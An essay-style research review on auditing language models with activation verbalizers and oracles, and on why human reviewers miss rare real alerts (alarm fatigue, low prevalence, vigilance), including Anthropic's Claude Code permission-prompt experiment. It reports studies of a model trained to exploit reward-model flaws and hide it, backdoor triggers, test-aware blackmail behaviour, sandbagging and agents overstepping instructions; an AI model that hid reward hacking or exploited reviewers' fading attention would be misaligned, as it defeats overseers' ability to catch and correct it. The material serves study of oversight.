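An explanation can mislead because of the layer it was drawn from. For an auditing exercise, researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. The model had learned about the flaws from synthetic documents describing an invented Oxford study. A verbalizer reading a layer just before the model's midpoint produced terms related to reward-model bias, and sometimes named the study. A verbalizer reading a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned specific habits, such as those the model had been taught to show, but not the reward models behind them. The three main Claude verbalizers in the paper reporting this result all read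 at two-thirds depth, and an auditor could not learn from their text that another layer held the more important fact.

Some information may be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on some behaviour. A model may be unable to name its own trigger even when other tools can detect it inside the model, and a verbalizer built from that model might fail too. The researchers call this concern speculative and say it has not hindered their audits so far. But an audit would have trouble revealing such a failure unless another method found what the verbalizer missed.

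The blackmail test is a firmer example because the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, yet this suspicion was missing from the explanations of tokens right beside it. Sampling too few tokens explains part of the shortfall in that evaluation, but it cannot explain these omissions.

Poor writing can hide information that an explanation contains. In the retraining runs by Lek and colleagues, each explanation gained an average of 0.7 to 1 extra writing defects, such as unfinished sentences, repetition or contradictions. Having another model tidy the text risks losing information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewriting explanations to be coherent made reconstruction substantially worse, while paraphrasing them, shuffling their points or translating them into French did little harm. The coherent version had lost its contradictory claims, and with them some information about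 the activation. Removing contradictions also removes a warning to the reader, who has good reason to doubt every name if an explanation gives one man three different ones.

### Whether the descriptions go beyond the input text

An explanation that only restates the transcript adds reading time but no information. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested two earlier methods for describing a model's activations in words, using questions such as which currency a country uses. On average, a model that saw only the input text, not the activations, did at least as well as both methods. With Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 64 per cent, the same as the better of the two.

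In a second experiment, Li and colleagues trained a target model, but not the verbalizer, on made-up facts about invented people. Both methods scored zero when asked for those facts. The researchers then trained only the verbalizer on the facts, and the trained method gave the "right" answer 12 to 45 per cent of the time, depending on the question. These answers came from the verbalizer's own training, since the target had never learned the facts.

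These experiments used models of about 8 billion parameters and predate natural language autoencoders, but the same doubt applies to the invented Oxford study. The verbalizer that named the study began as a copy of the model under investigation, so it may already have contained information about the study. This hardly matters to an auditor who wants to find out what the model has learned, because the information came from that model either way. It matters much more if the auditor also wants to claim that the model was using the information at a particular token.

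Secret-word tests give the best evidence that explanations draw at least partly on the activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and colleagues' oracles sometimes named the word a model was hiding, although the word was not in the prompt and the oracles had trained only on activations from unaltered models. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* reports recovering the word for most such models by describing the difference between the altered model's activations and the original's.

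A planted secret is unusually easy to spot because it stands out from the rest of the conversation. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested unplanted behaviour. Their system found odd responses to mostly real user prompts, edited the prompts and sampled 30 new responses to each version. In one case, the model Gemma misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the function's parameters were renamed from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

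An AI agent then had to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Some agents had only the transcript, while others could also consult an oracle, an autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder (an older tool that breaks activations into labelled features). The score was the chance that the agent ranked a random edit that changed the behaviour above one that did not. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.814 with the transcript alone and 0.808 to 0.812 with a tool. The explanations usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 3 of the 479 effective edits examined.

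The researchers also questioned how far earlier discoveries had depended on the explanations. They described four behaviours from the original autoencoder paper, but not their causes, to two Claude models that predate the paper. Each model named the published cause within its first three guesses in at least 60 per cent of attempts. For the 491 case, both named it first in all ten attempts. This weakens the case for using a verbalizer to explain behaviour that an auditor has already noticed. It is less relevant to scanning thousands of transcripts for unnoticed behaviour, which the researchers explicitly treated as a separate use.

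### When the reader asks the question

An activation oracle's answer can depend on how the auditor words the question. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalizers into oracles, simple rewordings moved test scores by about 10 points in either direction. In a test of whether a model was deliberately underperforming, for example, they compared "Why did the assistant answer with this?" with a question that suggested the reason was ethical concern.

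The oracles also confidently invented answers. When asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, one said the code "C4YOURSELF" was meant to be memorable, which had nothing to do with the case. The researchers found these inventions harder to recognise than a verbalizer's. The oracles' narrow training data probably made both faults worse.

Independent users of oracles for the open Qwen models had similar trouble. In one set of reasoning problems, a judge model classed about half of the oracle's answers as vague or generic. The users then took identical sentences from a model's work on complete problems and on problems with a necessary quantity missing. The oracle gave the same verdict on both versions in 53 of 54 cases, which suggests that it was responding to the words and not to the model's state. However, the model's state may not have reflected the missing quantity.

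Other users found that part of the problem was how people read the answers. When asked whether a response was sycophantic, an oracle nearly always answered "no", so its answers were no better than chance. The relative strength of "yes" and "no" inside the oracle still separated the cases fairly well, scoring 0.83 on a scale where chance is 0.5. These users also asked each question ten times and trusted only answers that came up at least eight times. On a secret-word task, this raised accuracy from 47 to 94 per cent, but only a fifth of cases produced an answer that met the threshold.

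### False reassurance

Šekrst and Geld warn that regulators may treat explanations as testimony, and a lack of incriminating explanations as exoneration. The prompt-editing study by Karvonen and colleagues offers some evidence that AI agents reading explanations make the second mistake. When an autoencoder's explanations changed an agent's prediction, the change was towards "no effect" more than 80 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell from 73 to 63 per cent on edits that changed the behaviour, and rose from 74 to 81 per cent on edits that did not.

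Treated as monitors, the agents lost 10 percentage points of sensitivity, and their false-positive rate fell by 7. They flagged fewer cases but were no better at telling which ones to flag. That might be a fair trade for a team with too many alerts, but the team would not have made it deliberately.

Bland explanations caused some of the errors. Asked to introduce a tabloid story about an actor who "gave the crew more than expected", Gemma invented an account of secret charity. Changing "crew" to "fans" removed the charity, but the explanation at "crew" mentioned only a 1960s television show, so the agent wrongly concluded that the word did not matter. In another case, the explanations were vivid but wrong. Gemma had looked up a streaming channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The agent leaned towards the right answer without the explanations,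 but changed its mind after reading their references to famous streamers.

Confident detail can also mislead a capable reader more than a weak one. In the same study, the researchers trained models to explain their own behaviour in prose, then gave the explanations to other models to predict the effects of edits. Weak predictors did better with the explanations, but strong ones did worse because the explanations made specific predictions that were often wrong. People may react differently from these models, and a human auditor who knows the reading rules might resist a made-up name. The rules offer less protection against a dull explanation because it contains no claim for the auditor to doubt.

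## How repeated false alerts wear down a reviewer's response

The calculations so far assume that a reviewer has a fixed chance of recognising a real case. Studies of nurses, doctors and computer users suggest that this chance falls as alerts that need no action accumulate. The cause matters because a remedy for one cause may not address another.

### Distrust, overload and habituation

In learned distrust, people notice how seldom an alert matters and adjust their response. A nurse whose last fifty alarms needed no action has good reason to expect the same of the next one. Overload is a shortage of time or attention. Someone with too many alerts will answer some hastily or not at all, even if they trust the system that raised them. Habituation is the fading of a response to something that keeps recurring in the same form, as when people stop hearing a clock tick, and it can happen even if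 the alerts are always right.

| Explanation | The response should weaken when | The response should recover when |
|---|---|---|
| Learned distrust | a smaller share of alerts is real | the alerts become more accurate |
| Overload | alerts or other work increase, even if most alerts are real | the workload falls |
| Habituation | the same alert keeps recurring, even if it is usually right | the alert changes its appearance or stops for a while |

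These causes are hard to separate outside a laboratory. A monitor with a high false-positive rate produces many similar alerts, most of them false, so all three explanations predict that people will respond less.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, connect learned distrust with probability matching, the tendency to act on a signal about as often as acting on it has proved useful. If a share $p$ of alerts is real and a reader opens the same share at random, the reader finds, on average, only a share $p$ of the real cases. In the earlier example of 40,086 alerts with 90 real cases, the reader would open about 90 alerts and find 0.2 real cases on average. The reader should instead open as many alerts as time allows if finding a real case justifies the effort of looking, and none otherwise.

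People can do much better than this if something helps them guess which alerts are real. The results of several studies below depend on whether people can make that guess.

### Bedside alarms

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive-care units for 31 days, a total of 2,558,760. Most were silent messages on a screen, but the audible ones came to 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Four nurse scientists reviewed 12,671 alarms for six serious disturbances of heart rhythm and judged 88.8 per cent of them false.

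Even correct alarms seldom called for treatment. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode by itself, the monitors correctly detected ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, 168 times. Treatment guidelines exclude episodes shorter than 30 seconds. Only 12 episodes lasted that long, and all of them were life-threatening.

The alarms were also spread very unevenly across patients. One patient, whose heartbeat registered only faintly on most of the monitor's leads, produced 45 per cent of the alarms that the nurse scientists judged. A nurse caring for that patient would have learned to expect false alarms much faster than the average suggests.

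Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how staff responded, and newer counts have the same limitation. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) reports 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit, 87 per cent of which lasted 30 seconds or less. So many brief alarms give staff plenty of reason to stop responding.

In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015), Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. When a potentially critical alarm sounded and no clinician was in the room, they timed how long the nurse took to come in or look through a window. They grouped these alarms by the number of non-actionable alarms from the same child's monitor in the previous two hours. An alarm counted as actionable if staff did something about it, or should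 have.

| Non-actionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care: minutes to answer half | Intensive care: minutes to answer 90% | Ward: minutes to answer half | Ward: minutes to answer 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 1.6 | 18.6 | 9.8 | 25.0 |
| 30 to 79 | 6.3 | 22.5 | 11.6 | 44.6 |
| 80 or more | 16.0 | 32.0 | 8.3 | 63.8 |

In intensive care, the typical response became ten times slower. On the ward, the median response time hardly changed, but the slowest responses took far longer, so a manager who looked only at the median would have missed the fatigue there.

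Learned distrust is a natural explanation for these results. When a nurse was away from the bedside, the phone showed only the room number and the word "monitor", so the child's recent alarms were one of the few clues to whether a new one mattered. But a child whose monitor goes off eighty times in two hours may also be sicker and make more work for the nurse, and the sample was too small for Bonafide and colleagues to adjust for workload. The group with the most prior alarms contained only 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward.

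A follow-up study published in 2017 casts doubt on the idea that nurses simply stop noticing alarms. The researchers filmed 38 nurses and 100 children for 551 hours. Becker's Hospital Review reported that only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable. According to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, nurses took an average of seven minutes to respond to alarms in general but less than one minute for actionable ones. If they had become habituated to the sound or distrusted all alarms equally, they should have been slow to respond to the actionable ones too.

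Part of that difference could come from how the researchers classified alarms. If they used the earlier study's definition, a nurse who arrived quickly may have found something to treat that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Fifty alarms are also a small sample. Still, Fierce Healthcare quotes Bonafide as saying that the nurses' "intuition was correct."

The other results of the follow-up fit more than one explanation. Nurses with a single patient responded faster, which suggests workload matters. Responses slowed slightly with each hour of a shift, which could be due to tiredness, habituation or distrust learned during the shift. Nurses with less than a year of experience responded faster than more experienced nurses, perhaps because they had heard fewer false alarms or because new staff are more cautious.

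An auditor may not be able to match the nurses' selectivity. The nurses knew their patients and could use information beyond the alarm. An auditor can check the transcript, but explanations are most valuable when they reveal something the transcript does not show. The auditor then has little else to go on, so past false alerts will probably influence their judgment more.

### Reminders and drug warnings

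Ancker and colleagues tested whether overload or habituation, which they call desensitisation, better explains alert fatigue. They used three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians received 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19 per cent of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

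Clinicians' acceptance of reminders was 30 per cent lower for each additional reminder per visit. It was also 10 per cent lower for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept a reminder.

The first of those effects is large enough for extra reminders to defeat their purpose. If each additional reminder caused a 30 per cent drop in acceptance, the number accepted per visit would be proportional to

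$$n \times 0.7^{\,n},$$

where $n$ is the number shown. This peaks at three reminders, and six would lead to about as many acceptances as one. The typical clinician in the study received 3.2 per visit. However, this calculation turns a comparison between clinicians into a prediction about what one clinician would do, and those who received more reminders may have had patients with more complicated needs.

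To test whether clinicians habituate to reminders, Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced ones for at least six months. Acceptance fell after an early peak for only one, a prompt to give older patients a flu vaccine, and many of those patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. This is evidence against habituation to a particular reminder, but the clinicians may already have been habituated to reminders in general, because they received thousands a year in the same format. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study that found the opposite, in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to about 35 per cent over 36 weeks.

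The effect of repeats is harder to interpret. Ancker and colleagues count repeats as overload because dismissing an uninformative reminder takes effort. But repetition also causes habituation, and a clinician who has already judged a reminder wrong for a patient has good reason to distrust it the next time. Clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time overrode 88 per cent of its repeats, compared with 52 per cent for those who accepted it. This looks more like clinicians repeating their first judgement than paying less attention to reminders in general.

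Ancker and colleagues also describe a randomised trial of public-health messages sent by email, fax or text message. A recipient's odds of recalling a message's content fell by 41 per cent for each additional message per week. This is consistent with overload, but the trial randomised the means of delivery, not the number of messages, so people who received more may have differed in other ways. Recall is also an imperfect measure of response, because someone can act on a message and then forget it.

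Override rates are a poor measure of fatigue, although researchers often use them. Many overrides are correct, and the rate can change without any change in reviewers' behaviour. In one hospital, pharmacists overrode 93 per cent of drug-interaction alerts before the hospital removed the irrelevant ones, and 86 per cent afterwards. Removing those alerts could explain the whole drop, even if the pharmacists paid no more attention than before. If they had been overriding 93 of every 100 alerts, and the hospital removed 50 that they always overrode, they would then override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86 per cent.

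Self-reports of fatigue can be misleading. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (2025) surveyed 70 nurses at a German hospital and found no significant difference in reported fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer, though so small a survey could have missed a moderate difference. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), one interviewee said that the hospital's alerts were so ineffective that staff did not rely on them, so "there's no fatigue involved there". People who have stopped responding to alerts may therefore report less fatigue than people who are still trying, and an organisation that surveys its reviewers could wrongly conclude that the first group is coping better.

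### Security analysts and their 99 per cent

Yang, Chen and colleagues collected 115 million network alerts from one security operations centre over four years, about 79,000 a day (*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, 2024). Yang's slides on the study (2024) list 227 reports of true attacks at the same centre over two decades, about eleven a year. The periods differ, so the two figures can't give a valid positive predictive value, but most alerts clearly had nothing to do with a successful attack.

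The figure in the title of *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) is a lead analyst's estimate of how many alarms were false, not a measurement. Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 security staff and interviewed 21 at seven centres, mostly in Britain. Of the 20 surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming.

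In the interviews, analysts distinguished between two kinds of "false positive". In a false alarm, no security-related event took place. A benign trigger correctly detects what its rule describes, but the circumstances turn out to be legitimate. For example, a rule that looked for outdated versions of Java worked perfectly but produced a flood of alarms, because many companies knowingly run them. Another customer apparently sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm because attackers use the words "drop table" as a command to delete part of a database. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of the supposed 99 per cent were benign triggers.

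Model auditors could use the same distinction between benign triggers and false alarms. If a verbalizer reports that a model is thinking about safety tests, and the user has asked for help designing a safety test, the report is a benign trigger. If the verbalizer made up the mention of tests, the report is a false alarm. Both take up the reader's time, but only the false alarm is a reason to doubt the verbalizer. A reader who calls both "false positives" may come to distrust a verbalizer that was right, when the problem was the rule used to flag its output.

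The interviews also suggest that analysts' distrust is selective. They had little respect for commercial tools that raised alarms without giving reasons, and more for alarms from their own rules, which combined several sources of evidence. This is the pattern learned distrust would produce, but the interviewees were describing their own habits, and nobody measured their mistakes. Incentives also affected their decisions. Analysts working for outside customers tended to pass on too many alarms for fear of missing something, while analysts whose managers count closed tickets have a reason to dismiss alarms quickly.

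Security staff interviewed by Kokulu and colleagues did not regard false positives as a major issue, which was part of the reason Alahmadi and colleagues began their own study. Some of the disagreement about how serious the problem is may come from the term "false positive", if analysts who see mostly benign triggers do not count them as false.

Two surveys deal largely with remedies. *Alert Fatigue in Security Operations Centres* (Tariq and colleagues, 2025) reviews the causes of alert fatigue and groups the remedies into automation, tools that support an analyst's own decisions, and collaboration between people and AI. *CINTEL for Cybersecurity*, a web page from CSIRO, the Australian research agency behind that survey, adds that analysts often ignore much of what AI systems show them. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu,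 Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews AI systems that filter, rank and link alerts or add context to them. Which remedy will work depends on the cause. For instance, a tool that adds context might restore trust but give an overloaded analyst more to read.

In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a working security centre real alarms from that centre and asked whether each indicated a true security problem. The employees were right in 83 per cent of cases but could seldom give a correct justification. The study did not vary the number of alarms, so it can't show whether fatigue caused the errors. It does suggest that experienced staff often recognise an alarm as harmless without being able to explain why. If auditors of model explanations work in the same way, a second reader will find little to check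 in the first one's notes.

### Approving an AI agent's commands

Anthropic has run the closest experiment on human oversight of AI. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users by default for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study with 1,053 paid professional testers, recruited by a research vendor to do coding work. They knew someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour the study was about. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which had no harmful effect if approved.

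Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, blocked the dangerous command. Auto mode, a classifier that decides in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Testers blocked the command about 17 per cent of the time when they met it early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of the time after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's performance did not change with session length.

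The decline is steep but accounts for few of the misses. If every tester had done as well as those who saw the command early, about 179 would have blocked it instead of 143, and 874 would still have approved it. Most testers may have approved the command even early on because they were used to clicking "approve" in their own work, didn't recognise the danger, or didn't care what happened to a project that wasn't theirs.

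The experiment doesn't separate the three explanations of alert fatigue, because after fifty prompts a tester has seen fifty apparently harmless commands, clicked through fifty similar boxes and spent longer at the task. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. That comparison would be fair if the command's timing was random, but Anthropic does not state how it chose the timing or how many testers were in each group. The people who reached fifty prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

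Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. It follows that both blocked 137 and both allowed 110. Testers therefore stopped 15 per cent of the commands that auto mode's classifier caught, but only 5 per cent of the 116 that it missed. A tester and the classifier together would have blocked 89.6 per cent of all the commands, barely more than the classifier alone. Multiplying their separate miss rates gives a prediction of about 90.5 per cent. The difference is small here because the testers caught so little, but it shows why a developer has to measure a reviewer on the cases that the automatic system misses.

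In ordinary use, people reject 3 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts and approve the other 97 per cent, but they reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents. The contrast suggests that people don't approve everything by reflex, but neither figure measures how many dangers they catch. Most prompts are probably safe, so a perfectly careful user might also approve 97 per cent of them, and a user can reject a plan just because they prefer a different design. Plans differ from permission prompts in several ways, including how much they contain and probably how often they appear, so the rejection rates don't show which difference explains the gap.

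Many users have also cut down the number of prompts they see. Anthropic found that 62 per cent had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25 per cent of interactive sessions began with the checks off. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors, 30 of which reported mainly negative effects. It describes similar behaviour among hospital staff, who in some cases deliberately disabled alarms that had become unbearable. Approval rates don't count the prompts that users have turned off, so they can understate how far oversight has declined.

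Anthropic chose the comparison and was testing a product it was about to make the default. It does not report how often the classifier or the testers blocked harmless commands in the experiment. This matters because a system that blocks everything would catch every danger. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that on other data the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents and missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In that post, Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who already reviews each action carefully.

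Evidence from real sessions is consistent with the experiment but weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work.

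The 13.6 per cent figure is not a reliable estimate of how well auditors would do. A permission prompt interrupts a programmer's real task, whereas an auditor knows that the task is to look for danger. That should help, though attentive people also miss rare targets. But auditors have to judge a few fragments of text about what a model might have been thinking, which is much harder than judging a clearly dangerous command.

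### The repeated explanation

No one has measured any of these effects on people reading explanations of activations, but such explanations have features that could cause all three. Readers will learn to discount claims about names and details, most of which are false. If they react as security analysts do, they may come to distrust the whole tool, including its more reliable claims about themes. The volume of text is also likely to overload them unless a developer limits how much each person reads.

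Explanations of neighbouring tokens often have much the same content, like a reminder that comes back for the same patient. A reader who has dismissed a claim at one token may well dismiss it at the next. Yet Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims which recur across tokens are more likely to be true, so if readers habituate to repeated claims, their attention will fade most for the claims that deserve it most.

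## Why attentive reviewers still miss rare targets

Even reviewers who trust their alerts, have time to read them and try hard miss a larger share of real cases when those cases are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mainly through visual search, in which a person decides whether a display contains a target, such as a knife in an X-rayed bag.

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed that people searching displays somewhat like those on a baggage scanner missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare. Participants missed 7 per cent of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30 per cent when only one display in a hundred did, according to Fleck and Mitroff's *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007).

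If the effect carries over to audits, a reader's chance of recognising a real case ($s_3$ in the earlier formula) depends partly on how common real cases are in the queue. A developer that tests its readers on a set where half the transcripts are dangerous will then overestimate how many they catch in ordinary work.

### Stopping early and demanding more evidence

*Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* (Wolfe and Van Wert, 2010) explains the effect with two thresholds. The decision criterion is the amount of evidence a searcher needs before calling an item a target as they look at one item after another. The quitting threshold sets how long they search before answering "no". When targets are rare, people demand more evidence and also give up sooner. In these experiments, the time people took to answer "no" varied with prevalence, but the time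 they took to report a target did not. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* notes that people look at fewer objects in each display as targets become rarer, which also fits this account.

Signal detection theory can show whether people have become worse at telling targets from harmless items or just more reluctant to say "yes". Write $H$ for a person's sensitivity and $F$ for the person's false-positive rate. Let $z$ convert a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. Then

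$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right],$$

where $d'$ measures how well the person tells the two apart and $c$ how reluctant the person is to say "yes".

Fleck and Mitroff asked people to find a tool among toys, fruit, clothing and birds. Ten of them could not change an answer once they had given it. Their average miss and false-alarm rates give these values of $d'$ and $c$:

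| Displays containing a tool | Tools missed | False alarms | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 |

Misses tripled while $d'$ stayed the same. The $d'$ values match this closely partly by luck, because the lowest false-alarm rate is based on only about six errors by the whole group.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a much larger body of evidence, 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not change reliably. The true shift may be smaller, since small studies reported the largest shifts, which can be a sign that studies with weak results went unpublished. Most of the low-prevalence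 conditions had targets in 2 to 5 per cent of displays, so the analysis provides little evidence about prevalence below 1 per cent, which an audit may well have.

Some of this strictness is reasonable. Under the formula given earlier, the best threshold rises with the odds against a target, which are 1 to 1 at 50 per cent prevalence and 49 to 1 at 2 per cent. For a searcher with a $d'$ of 3.7, the best $c$ therefore rises by $\ln 49 / 3.7$, or about 1.05, provided the relative harm of misses and false alarms stays the same. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, the searchers' $c$ rose by only about 0.8. Their main problem was that they were too strict at every prevalence. Their answers would have suited a task in which a false alarm was three to nine times as bad as a miss, yet the instructions had stressed that they must not miss any "dangerous" items. However, this calculation treats every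 miss as a considered judgement, and Fleck and Mitroff argue that many were not.

### Hasty answers

Fleck and Mitroff gave another ten people the same task and an extra key that let them reverse their answer to the previous display. With this key, people missed 4 per cent of tools at 50 per cent prevalence and 10 per cent at both lower levels. Without their corrections, they would have missed 8, 19 and 27 per cent, about as many as the group without the key. Evidently people often noticed the tool just after answering "no", the answer they had given to hundreds of earlier displays. People without the key slowed down after missing a rare tool, even though nobody had told them of the mistake.

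Fleck and Mitroff concluded that low prevalence might not be a general cause of misses, but ten people are weak evidence for that. Misses still rose from 4 to 10 per cent in the group with the key. The rise was not statistically significant, but a real effect could easily go undetected in such a small group.

Other experiments found misses that haste does not explain. When Wolfe and colleagues penalised fast answers with "speeding tickets", people slowed down but kept missing rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff suggested that these people may have just waited before starting to search. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed* (2009). *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect* (2015) describes four experiments, some of which showed items in rapid succession instead of all at once, and attributes the effect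 to perception. Lapses of attention may also contribute. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 people searching for targets at 10 or 50 per cent prevalence.

An auditor who spends a minute and a half on each explanation is working very differently from someone who answers in under three seconds. But an auditor who dismisses hundreds of items with the same click might well make the kind of slip that Fleck and Mitroff describe, and an undo button would be easy to add. The button would have helped the testers in Anthropic's permission experiment less, because in real work an approved command runs at once.

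### Trained screeners and very rare targets

Wolfe and colleagues replicated the low-prevalence effect with baggage images and tried seven ways of reducing it, including having people search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, detection improved only when people were given bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also increased false alarms.

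Professional training does not seem to remove the effect. Wolfe and colleagues tested 125 newly trained airport screeners on five sets of simulated bags. Banned objects were rare in every set except the fourth, as Hopkin describes in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. The screeners detected more of them in that set and kept some of the improvement when the objects became rare again. Practice may account for part of the gain, since they had already completed three sets. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals across the studies they combined.

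Laboratories can't easily study targets much rarer than 1 in 100, because each person would need thousands of trials to see a few. Mitroff and Biggs (2013), in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, avoided this problem by using data from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players inspect X-rayed luggage. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, a summary by the Association for Psychological Science, reports that the data came from about 200 million trials. Thirty of the game's 78 illegal items each appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Players spotted these items only 27 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time.

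Detection closely followed the logarithm of an item's frequency (adjusted $R^2$ of 0.92), so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered the detection rate by about the same number of percentage points. Some of the rare items may also have been harder to recognise, and players of a phone game have little reason to be careful. Still, the study raises the possibility that reviewers miss the rarest forms of a target more often than its overall prevalence would suggest. Cancer can appear on a mammogram in several ways, for example, and one of these, a distortion in the structure of the breast tissue, appears in fewer than 0.05 per cent of cases.

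Dangerous behaviour in a language model can also take many forms. In the earlier example, a filter raised the share of real cases in the readers' queue to about one in 15. If those cases were spread evenly over fifty kinds of behaviour, each kind would appear in one item in 750, or 0.13 per cent, which is ultra-rare by the game's standards. A reader might therefore do well on average and still miss most examples of a particular kind.

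### Long sessions

A decline in performance during a session is a different problem from rarity, though the two often occur together. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that the British air force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth in 1943 to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines. In Mackworth's best-known test, people spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank clock face in small, regular steps and responded whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. *Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task* puts the start of the decline at 30 minutes.

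Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, and Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, write that its cause is still a central problem after more than 75 years. Researchers have long disputed whether tired observers see less or just become more reluctant to respond. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1970s review that found evidence for both. Sensitivity ($d'$) did not fall in more than ten studies, but it fell in several that used a version of the clock test.

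European regulations allow airport screeners to inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, thinks this limit probably comes from laboratory studies of vigilance, not from studies of baggage screening.

Breast screening provided a much better test. In England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms, usually working through a batch in the same order. If attention fades during a batch, both readers will be least attentive to the same women's mammograms. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) randomly assigned batches from 1.19 million women to be read by both readers in the same order or in opposite orders. With opposite orders, one reader would be fresh for the mammograms the other read last, so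 the pair should have found more cancers.

Readers detected cancer in 0.88 per cent of women when the two readers went through the cases in opposite orders, and in 0.87 per cent when they used the same order. The proportions of women recalled for further tests and of women on whom the two readers disagreed also hardly differed.

This result alone doesn't rule out a real decline, because reversing the order could be a poor remedy for one. But Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also measured individual readers' performance within a batch, and the odds of detecting cancer were almost identical for the first and fortieth case. The proportion of women they recalled fell from 6.4 per cent at the start of a batch to 4.6 per cent at the fortieth case, so the readers were raising fewer false alarms while finding about as many cancers.

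A batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, and the trial could not yet count cancers the readers had missed. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) used the same trial's data to follow readers through up to 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more, and included cancers that were found within three years. They again found no significant drop in detection. The recall rate fell from 4.7 to 3.2 per cent, and the average time per case fell from 74 to 55 seconds.

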